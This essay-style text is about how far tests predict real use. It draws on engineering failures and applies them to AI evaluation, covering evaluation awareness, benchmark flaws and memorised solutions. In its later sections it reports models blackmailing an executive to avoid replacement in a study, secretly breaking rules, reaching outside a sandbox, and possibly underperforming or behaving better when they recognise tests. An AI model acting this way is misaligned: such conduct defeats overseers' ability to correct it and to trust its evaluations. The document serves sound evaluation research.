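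The calculation that failed aligned the guidance unit before launch and had no purpose in flight. Ariane 4's engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. Lions presumes they thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

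The engineers had also considered the danger of oversized numbers. An analysis had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that those three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. That margin existed on Ariane 4, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it.

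The guidance unit had passed its supplier's tests in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but the supplier never tested it with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The unit could therefore pass verification while being wrong for the rocket. When engineers simulated whole flights, they replaced the real guidance units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already proven and partly because the test equipment could not match the units' precision. Lions accepts that these arguments were technically valid but thinks the engineers should have given up some precision to test the real units in the complete system.

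After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. One simulated flight along that trajectory before launch would have exposed the fault. GE's alarm software, by contrast, had run for three million hours without its fault appearing.

Lions wants every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. With one, anyone reusing the guidance unit could have compared its limit for horizontal speed with Ariane 5's flight path before running any test. The programme treated software as correct until someone showed a fault in it, and Lions wants engineers to do the reverse.

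### A crowd on the Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender suspension footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When large groups crossed, the bridge swayed sideways so much that people had trouble walking and held on to the sides. The sway died down when they stopped or left. The bridge closed two days later.

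The engineering firm Arup, which had worked on the design, then ran tests with volunteers walking on the bridge. Two of its engineers describe them in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Arup found that as the deck moved sideways, each walker pushed it further in the direction it was already going, with an average force proportional to its speed:

F = k × V.

Here V is the deck's sideways speed and k is about 300 newton-seconds per metre. If the deck moves at 0.1 metres per second, each walker adds a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three kilograms.

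Every bridge also has some damping, the friction and similar effects that drain energy from a sway. Like the walkers' push, damping produces a force proportional to the deck's speed, but it acts in the opposite direction. Both forces grow together as the sway grows, so the size of the sway does not affect which of them is stronger. That depends on the number of walkers. In *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, Low and Burnton, also of Arup, give the critical number as

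N = 4πcfM / (µk).

M is the mass that takes part in the sway, in kilograms, and f is the number of sways per second. The damping, c, is expressed as a fraction of the minimum that would stop the bridge from swinging back and forth. The factor µ accounts for where people walk, because a push has more effect where the deck moves more. It is 0.5 for people spread evenly along a span that bends in a simple wave. The numerator is the strength of the bridge's damping, and the denominator is the amount of that damping each walker cancels.

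Suppose an imaginary bridge has M = 100,000 kilograms, sways once per second and has damping of 1 per cent. The numerator is about 12,566 and the denominator is 150, so the critical number is 84 people. With 80 people walking on the bridge, damping removes energy faster than they supply it and the sway does not build up, but with 90 the sway can grow until people can no longer walk normally.

Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test on the bridge's north span, which he followed as an independent adviser. Arup gradually increased the number of people walking back and forth. The deck's sideways movement grew only slightly until there were 166 people, then increased so violently that the test had to stop. The span has room for perhaps 700 people.

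If someone had tested that span with 150 walkers every day for a year, it would probably have passed all 365 tests, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 1 per cent per crossing. A full crowd would still have made it sway. Arup's engineers wrote in Ingenia that a bridge's good performance below the critical load "is not a guide to its future performance" above it. Even a test above the critical number can mislead. Low and Burnton report that the sway did not always start as soon as enough people were walking, and might need a trigger such as a gust of wind. They advise designers to assume that a trigger will always occur.

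According to the formula, doubling the damping doubles the number of people a bridge can carry. Arup added 37 fluid dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and more than 50 devices with weights that move against the sway. Arup wanted to raise the sideways damping from 1 per cent or less to between 15 and 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the imaginary bridge could carry about 1,680 walkers instead of 84.

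Arup then tested the result at full scale. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at different speeds, and Newland reports that the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. Such a test was possible because there is a limit to how crowded a bridge can get. Arup's trials showed that above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers can no longer move freely, and they push the deck less. The engineers designed the dampers for two people per square metre, which left a margin above the worst crowd they expected.

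### Who decides whether a test resembles use?

Sociologists who study technology have argued that no test can settle whether it resembles actual use. In *Testing – One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993), Trevor Pinch observes that people who rely on a test must project its result onto actual use, which requires judging that the two are similar enough. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. Engineers who suspect that a difference matters can run another test, but someone then has to judge whether that test is similar enough to actual use.

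*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, describes a dispute over whether tests could show how accurate missiles would be in a war. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a nuclear war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Sceptics argued that differences in the Earth's gravity along that route, among other things, could spoil the missiles' accuracy. Defenders thought that engineers understood these effects well enough to correct for them. Testing could not settle the dispute, because the United States could not fire missiles over the Arctic at the Soviet Union without attacking it.

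John Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) examines the bird-strike test for jet engines. Before regulators approve an engine, its maker has to fire dead birds into it while it runs. Someone must decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the engine. Downer shows that experts have disputed such choices, and that some would prefer artificial birds because real ones vary. Uniform birds make the test easier to repeat, but may also make it less like a collision with a flock of geese. These disputes would remain even if the birds and instruments had no faults. Matching a test to real use is also difficult for software. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defence systems need very different software settings for field tests and for real use.

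Tests can support conclusions about use, even though each test relies on a judgement of similarity and each check on that judgement relies on another. Engineers can use a theory to state which differences matter, and then check the theory against what happens elsewhere. In Arup's formula, the relevant quantities are a bridge's mass, damping and frequency of sway, and the number of people walking on it. Whether the bridge hangs from cables or rests on an arch matters only through its effect on those quantities. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, concluded that the same sway could occur on any bridge that moves sideways less than about 1.3 times a second, given enough people. They also tried a few prototype dampers on the bridge before fitting the full set, and the results matched their predictions.

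Engineers have checked such predictions on other bridges too. *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* describes a 140-metre footbridge for which studies had predicted uncomfortable movement under a crowd. When 150 volunteers walked on it for several minutes, the sideways vibration steadily increased, much as it had in London. The test could have shown the prediction to be wrong, so the result is evidence that the engineers had identified the right quantities.

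The Millennium Bridge shows the limits of both theory and field data. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) counts at least 30 bridges that have swayed sideways under pedestrians, with evidence going back to 1972. In 1975, a crowd of demonstrators set a large road bridge in Auckland swaying. Field data that could have prompted a crowd test had therefore existed for 28 years when the Millennium Bridge opened, but Arup's engineers say that most bridge designers did not know of such cases because few people had published them.

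The explanation for the sway has also changed. Arup believed that it began when people fell into step with the moving deck. Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers who are out of step can start it, because their sideways pushes do not cancel out once the deck moves. When the deck moves left, the lean of each person's supporting leg changes, so some people push harder and others less hard. On average, the change in force is in the direction the deck is already moving. In their account, walkers fall into step later, if at all. They base this on observations of real bridges and simulations of three models of walking.

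Arup's formula still holds after the revision, because it is based on a measured force and works whatever causes that force. But anyone who believed that walking in step was the cause might try to protect a bridge by keeping its frequency away from that of people's steps. Belykh and colleagues consider that approach potentially dangerous, since walkers could start a sway at other frequencies. Arup understood the problem well enough to repair this bridge, but its explanation could have misled people about which other bridges were at risk.

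Passing a test cannot prove that the test was relevant, as the sociologists rightly say, but some judgements of relevance are much better than others. An assessor can ask which differences between test and use the developer thinks are harmless, why, and whether anyone has looked for evidence to the contrary. On Ariane 5, engineers had assumed that the difference in flight path was harmless to the guidance unit, and comparing two numbers would have shown that it was not.

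### Distribution shift in AI models

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a systematic difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The Patriot, Ariane 5 and the Millennium Bridge all encountered one. For an AI model the effect can be worse, because the new conditions may differ both from the examples that shaped its behaviour and from the evaluations that checked it. A model can be very reliable on familiar tasks without being robust, meaning reliable when conditions change.

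AI developers have no equivalent of Arup's formula. They cannot yet calculate from a model's internal settings which changes in conditions will make it fail, so they mostly have to find out by testing. But they can test and correct their systems more easily than the engineers could. Arup needed hundreds of volunteers to vary the size of a crowd, while an AI company can run a task in thousands of variations overnight. The Patriot's corrected software had to travel across the world by air and road in wartime, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all users at once. Models also cope with many tasks that nobody tested, so many changes in conditions do no harm.

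A change of conditions can matter a lot even when nothing dangerous is involved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable, and no model fully met the standard on any task.

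On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Many benchmarks use questions with answers that a computer can mark, and it is hard to write such a question about which of ten findings is most important. The gap is not a general measure of the two models, because Epoch's work is unusual and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking. But someone choosing a model for Epoch's work based on the index would have thought the choice hardly mattered.

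Five conditions are especially worth comparing between an AI model's tests and its intended use: task length, available tools, the number of copies running, the stakes and the users.

Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in one step in 1,000, it will complete about 90 per cent of tasks with 100 steps and fewer than 1 per cent of tasks with 5,000. This assumes a constant error rate, but the Patriot's error grew with every hour, and a model may likewise become less accurate as it builds on its own earlier mistakes. The only way to be sure is to test the model on some tasks as long as the real ones.

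Tools change what a model can do. A model that has only written text may have a good record, but that record contains no information about what it does with access to email, a company's files or a bank account. Giving a proven model a new tool is like putting a proven guidance unit on a new rocket. The assessor should ask which results come from the model with the tools it will have in use, and whether anyone has repeated the older tests since the tools changed.

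Testing one copy of a model 2,000 times is also different from running 2,000 copies together. On the Millennium Bridge, each person's push was harmless, but the combined pushes made the bridge sway. Copies of an AI model could overload a website or move a market if they all reacted to the same news in the same way. They also share their faults, so having one copy check another may catch accidental slips but not a mistake that both are disposed to make. The number of copies has no natural limit, unlike the size of a crowd on a bridge, so the developer has to set one before testing at full scale.

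Higher stakes change how people use a system. A Patriot crew on exercise could switch the system off after a few hours, but a crew guarding an air base against missiles had reason to keep it running. Someone testing an AI model with imaginary money has little reason to spend a month looking for a way to cheat it, while a thief may have good reason to do so when the money is real. The model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

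Finally, the users may differ from the testers. A company's staff and contractors know roughly what the model is for and tend to write clear requests. The public includes children, people in distress, people writing in their second or third language, and people who believe whatever the model outputs. For example, someone without medical training may misunderstand a sound medical answer that a doctor would understand.

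Several of these conditions can change at once. A company that turns a chatbot into an agent for managing its customers' accounts makes the tasks longer, adds tools and raises the stakes. Testing each change separately would miss failures that occur only when two of them are combined.

Where the intended use goes beyond the tests, a developer can extend the tests or restrict the use. After instruments measured Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swaying under crowds from a balloon festival, its trust began closing the bridge at the festival's busiest times. Restarting the Patriot every few hours would have kept it within the running time its designers had assumed. An AI company can limit how long an agent runs, which tools it has and how many copies work at once, and relax each limit after testing beyond it. Some researchers argue that this approach would fail for AI far more capable than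 people, because no safe test could reproduce the conditions that matter most. The limits are practical for present systems, though they cost the company money while they last.

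## Check whether the test itself can be trusted

A test can match the conditions of use and still give a false result. The item tested may differ from the products people will use, the measuring instrument may be inaccurate, or the pass criterion may reward the wrong thing. A system may also recognise the test and behave better during it.

### The Comet's strengthened cabin

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made changes to address every likely cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

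The modifications after Elba did not deal with metal fatigue in the cabin, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, and a cabin takes such a load every time the crew pressurises it for a flight. De Havilland had run a test in 1953 that seemed to rule this danger out. The company pressurised the front section of a Comet cabin about 16,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window, according to the British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

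But de Havilland had used the same section before, to prove that the cabin was strong enough. In those earlier tests it had raised the pressure to twice the normal working level, although the rules required only one and a third times. The overload changed the metal:

- At normal pressure, the stress at the window corners was about 43,000 pounds per square inch, by the investigators' later estimate. The alloy broke at about 65,000.
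- If stress had simply doubled with pressure, the corners would have reached 86,000 and broken.
- They survived because the metal there stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the metal around it.
- When the pressure fell, the stretch remained. At normal pressure the corners then carried less stress than those of a new aircraft, so they took longer to crack.

After the Naples crash, government researchers put a Comet from the airline's fleet into a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin failed at a window corner after 1,830 simulated flights, on top of the 1,230 real flights the plane had already made.

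| Cabin | Ever raised to twice working pressure? | Pressurised flights, real or simulated, before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | About 16,000 |
| Aircraft in the water tank | No | 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | No | 900 |

Divers could not reach the Naples wreck, so the investigators inferred its cause from its similarity to the Elba crash. The tank test left out vibration and some other loads, and one researcher thought that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

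The overload may not explain the whole difference. The inquiry called it "at any rate a partial explanation" and noted that, under high stress, one structure can last at least nine times as long as another that is supposedly identical. De Havilland's section lasted about five times as long as the aircraft in the tank, which chance alone could explain. It lasted about eighteen times as long as the Naples aircraft, which is harder to explain by chance. The section was also incomplete. A stiff wall closed its open end near the windows, and nobody could tell whether the wall made the section stronger or weaker.

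The same variation means that even an untouched specimen would have been weaker evidence than de Havilland thought. The one cabin it tested lasted 16,000 flights. If that cabin happened to be among the strongest, the weakest could have failed after 16,000 ÷ 9, or about 1,800 flights, so the test could not guarantee 10,000 flights for the whole fleet.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought the margin was ample. The inquiry found his judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

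AI developers also need to check what was done to a model before and after its evaluation. A company may evaluate an early version and release a later one, or change the safeguards in between. If it has trained the model on scenarios like those in the evaluation, the model may have improved only on such scenarios. The 1956 rule suggests setting aside some evaluations and never using them to change the model.

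### The device that shaped Hubble's mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that it could not focus properly. It should have gathered 70 per cent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that light was spread over a radius seven times as large. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) found that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the main mirror very precisely into the wrong shape.

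The opticians had repeatedly measured the mirror and polished away its errors. To measure it, they reflected light off it through a device called a null corrector, which showed where the surface departed from the intended shape. The device contained two small mirrors and a lens, and their spacing had to be right to within 10 micrometres. The lens was out of place by 1.3 millimetres, 130 times that tolerance.

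Investigators reconstructed the likely mistake in a laboratory. Technicians had set the lens's position by reflecting a beam of light off the end of a metal rod. A cap over the rod had a small hole for the beam and a coating to prevent reflections, but some of the coating had broken away. The beam apparently bounced off the bare patch instead of the rod. The adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough to match this measurement, so someone added spacers.

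Perkin-Elmer used the same device to shape the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror and to check the finished shape. The mirror matched the device's template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was better than the contract required. Its true error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the permitted amount. Repeating the measurement could have revealed random errors but not this one, because the mistake was in the device and would have produced the same excellent result each time.

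Two simpler devices did reveal the error. One imitated the light from a perfect mirror, which should have produced no distortion in the null corrector but did. The other, a second null corrector made only of lenses, showed the same kind of distortion when Perkin-Elmer used it to measure the mirror's curvature. The company's optical staff blamed both results on flaws in the simpler devices.

They dismissed both results because they believed only the main device was precise enough for the job. But an instrument too crude to confirm a fine measurement may still catch a large mistake. The investigators found the lens-only device accurate to better than 0.02 of a wavelength, and the mirror's error was about twenty times that. Dismissing both results also meant assuming that two different devices had flaws that happened to produce the same distortion.

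Few other people saw the evidence, though they might have judged it differently. NASA's investigators report that the company's design scientists and managers did not know about the conflicting data, and that quality inspectors had no access to the room where technicians assembled the device. The project was over budget, late and under threat of cancellation. Eastman Kodak, which NASA had hired through Perkin-Elmer to make a spare mirror, checked its work with two null correctors of different types. The investigators had every reason to believe that Kodak's mirror was the right shape.

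In AI development, the counterpart of the null corrector is often another AI model that grades answers nobody has time to read. If developers use the same grader to train a model and then to score it, the model may learn to match the grader's mistakes, and its high score will not reveal them. Experts can catch a gross error by reading a few hundred randomly chosen answers, though they cannot measure small improvements this way. An assessor should ask whether any result disagreed with the main one and, if so, who decided to set it aside.

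### A benchmark that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes a set of automated tests the model has not seen. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. AI companies widely used it to compare models.

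By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's review of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

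Many of the tests required details that the problem had not mentioned. In one case, a repair passed only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. Eighty-two problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer without inside knowledge would probably have scored no more than about 84 per cent.

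OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, so that material must have been in their training data. Google's model produced the exact fix for a problem, including the line numbers, from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced a feature that the hidden tests required.

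Unfair tests lowered the scores and memorised solutions raised them. These errors do not cancel out, because a model that has memorised more solutions gains more. The benchmark could therefore rank models wrongly as well as misstate their ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. In one, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. At the time of the audit, the best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of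 that score came from broken ones.

Work may pass a sound test and still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches had untidy code, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the bug.

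The reviewers' judgments were imperfect too. When METR showed them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68 per cent. After METR adjusted the models' results for this, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again.

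METR also looked for tests that wrongly rejected good repairs, and found them on only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's higher figure of 59.4 per cent comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. As a share of the whole benchmark, OpenAI's count is about 16 per cent. METR's result is compatible with that, because one case in 27 allows a true rate of up to about 17 per cent, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three.

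An overly strict pass mark is safe in a test of whether a model behaves well, because it only makes the developer more cautious than necessary. But in a test for a dangerous skill, rejecting correct solutions makes the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI uses measures of programming ability to help decide what safeguards its models need, so wrongly rejecting solutions matters as well as wrongly accepting them. An assessor can ask for samples of the passes and failures and have someone competent mark them again by hand.

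### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to detect. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

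The evidence had come from a small university project. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to know how much diesel cars polluted in ordinary driving, so it hired an engine research centre at West Virginia University. The centre's slides give the price as about $69,000, a little over a third of its first proposal (CAFEE, 2019). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported on a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

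The team fitted each car with portable equipment that measured its exhaust as it drove. The five test routes included motorways in Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb into the hills (CAFEE, 2016). According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the team also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

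The California regulator's laboratory also tested both Volkswagens. The magazine article *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* reports that the first laboratory results impressed Marc Besch, the student who ran that part of the work. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same routes, so neither the roads nor the portable equipment could easily explain the Volkswagens' high road emissions.

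These measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Many cars pollute more on a hill or in traffic than on laboratory rollers, and a faulty part could have greatly increased emissions. But the team had measured the same cars on the road and in the laboratory, so the regulators had a specific gap to explain. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept giving good results.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

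Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. It can arise without anyone programming it in. Tests often look different from real use because their tasks are tidier, their characters have stock names, and the crucial document turns up exactly when it is needed. A model trained to find patterns in text may learn to recognise these differences.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote a rule into the cars' software to detect emissions tests, and investigators could find it and show what it did. A model that can tell tests from use may have no such rule. Recognising a test could change its behaviour a lot, slightly or not at all, and the effect may vary between tasks, so evidence that a model recognises tests does not show that it cheats on them.

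One way to measure the ability is to ask the model. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Developers have released much stronger models since. The method measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices unprompted.

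Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers also count how often a model says, unasked, that it may be being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such remarks in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one automated audit. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 often voiced the same suspicion. These counts leave out suspicions that a model does not put into words. A developer could also lower the count by training a model not to make such remarks, without changing whether it recognises a test.

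Neither measurement shows whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models to work at a fictional company, where the models could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

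That gap is large, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's stated belief may not be what drives its choice. Schoen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, by altering the models' written reasoning. The models secretly broke rules less often when their reasoning included the idea that they were in a test than when it did not. So recognising a test does change behaviour in at least some models and tests.

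### What recognition does to a clean record

The rule of three can be adapted to allow for recognition. Take the worst case, a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction m of the situations that it takes to be real, and recognises a fraction r of its tests. It will then misbehave in (1 − r) × m of all its tests. If it passes n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on m is about

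3 / (n × (1 − r)).

In other words, only the tests that the model failed to recognise count as evidence. For 1,800 clean tests, about the size of Anthropic's sandbox evaluation, the limits are:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Upper limit on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 1 in 600 |
| 50% | 900 | 1 in 300 |
| 90% | 180 | 1 in 60 |
| 99% | 18 | 1 in 6 |
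| All | 0 | No limit |

A developer can make up for moderate recognition by running more tests. If the model recognises half the tests, the upper limit doubles, and running twice as many brings it back down. The evidence becomes very weak only when the model recognises nearly all of them, and then a small error in measuring the recognition rate changes the limit a lot. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. In practice, the scenarios that offer the strongest temptation are often the most contrived, so the model may be more likely to recognise the tests that matter most.

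Mythos 5.2 reached outside Anthropic's sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. It also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested, so part of the improvement could come from recognizing the tests, though the failure rates alone don't show how much. It would help to know the failure rate in scenarios where the model voiced no suspicion, because recognition would be a less likely explanation if that rate fell just as far.

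There are good reasons to think that models often behave the same way when they recognise a test. They fail many tests that they have openly identified as tests, as Claude Opus 4 did in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it had concluded it was being tested. When a test measures skill, recognising it does not supply the answer, unless the model has memorised it. Airline pilots know when they are in a simulator, and the exercise still shows who cannot land with one engine. A model could deliberately score below its ability, but it would need a reason to.

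A model can behave well only in tests if training has also given it a tendency to behave differently elsewhere. Developers do not intend to create this tendency, and a model that is helpful and careful out of habit will behave that way whether or not it suspects a test. But training might produce the tendency by accident, because the episodes in which developers reward good behaviour often resemble tests.

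Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. If a model treats an elaborate scenario as a story or a puzzle, it may play the villain because nothing real is at stake. So an alarming result from an obviously artificial test also needs checking.

### Making recognition matter less

Developers can make their tests more like real use by building scenarios from real user requests, with permission, and giving the model working copies of real software instead of crude imitations. They can then mix the tests with records of real use and ask a model to tell which are which. If the model does no better than chance, it has little basis for behaving differently in the tests.

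Realism is hardest to achieve in the tests where it matters most. Few real records exist of an AI model with the opportunity to sabotage a power station, so testers have to invent the situation. A convincing imitation of a large organisation is expensive to build. Connecting the model to the real organisation would make the test perfectly realistic, but any misbehaviour would do real harm. A newer model may also detect flaws in a scenario that the previous model missed, so developers need to repeat the sorting check with each new model.

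Studying real use is the nearest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens around California. A company can compare the model's rate of misbehaviour in a random sample of real conversations with its rate in tests on similar tasks. A large gap would be a warning whatever its cause. But this evidence arrives only after people have begun to rely on the model, and it includes few examples of rare harms. Privacy also limits what a company may read. Reviewers can miss misbehaviour in real work because nobody knows the right answer beforehand, whereas the West Virginia team could compare its readings with a legal limit.

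Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test, even when it doesn't say so. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity associated with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model misbehaved more after some of these changes, which is evidence that recognising the tests had improved its results.

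This experiment depends on how well researchers can find the patterns linked to recognising a test. If suppressing a pattern changes nothing, recognition may have no effect on behaviour, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern. If behaviour gets worse, the cause may be general damage to the model, so researchers also need to make random changes of the same size for comparison. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the experiment because they lack access to the model's internal settings, but they can ask the developer whether it has done one and how the failure rate changed.

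## Test the assembled system together with the people who run it

Even a sound test under the right conditions may cover only one part of the system people will rely on. Engineers usually test parts separately first, because this is cheap and shows where a fault lies. But two parts can each meet their specifications and still cause an accident together. In the Ariane 5 accident, for example, the guidance unit shut down exactly as specified.

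Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. Kroll and colleagues explain that, on this view, accidents can occur even when no component has failed. For example, a valve that opens every time someone presses a button is perfectly reliable, but it is dangerous if one person can press the button while another is working inside the pipe. Leveson also compared spacecraft accidents whose technical causes looked very different and found that people had made the errors for strikingly similar reasons.

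Testing everything together is the obvious remedy, but such tests are expensive and each one covers very little. If a system has ten parts and each part can be in any of ten conditions, testing the parts separately takes 100 tests. The assembled system has 10^10 combinations of conditions, so 1,000 full tests would cover only one in ten million of them.

The task is easier if the dangerous interaction involves only two parts. The 45 pairs of parts have 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in all. Each full test includes 45 of these, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all. Someone still has to know which conditions to include. The failure that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander involved two parts, and the engineers who worked on one of them had already seen the relevant condition.

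### Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had left out radio transmissions during the descent, so investigators had no data from the last minutes. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) finds little doubt about the probable cause, though it could not rule out others. It reconstructs the failure like this:

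- About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander's three legs unfolded. Each had a sensor to detect touchdown, and the jolt of unfolding could make a sensor give a false signal, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds.
- The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two.
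- About a minute later, 40 metres up, the software began to act on touchdowns. It first checked whether any sensor was still giving a signal, which would have meant that the sensor was faulty. None was, because the jolt had passed.
- The software had never erased the touchdown it recorded earlier, so it shut off the engines. The lander fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles an hour).

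Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a chamber as cold as Mars. Both times, one leg gave a false signal lasting at least 25 milliseconds, long enough to have stopped the engines.

The software met its written specification. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was just above the ground, but the software specification omitted this restriction. Another requirement was for the software to start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor's workload constant. This was a sensible precaution, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions, but it exposed the software to the false signals. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown signs of those signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown software without the person responsible for the sensors and did not consider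 the signals.

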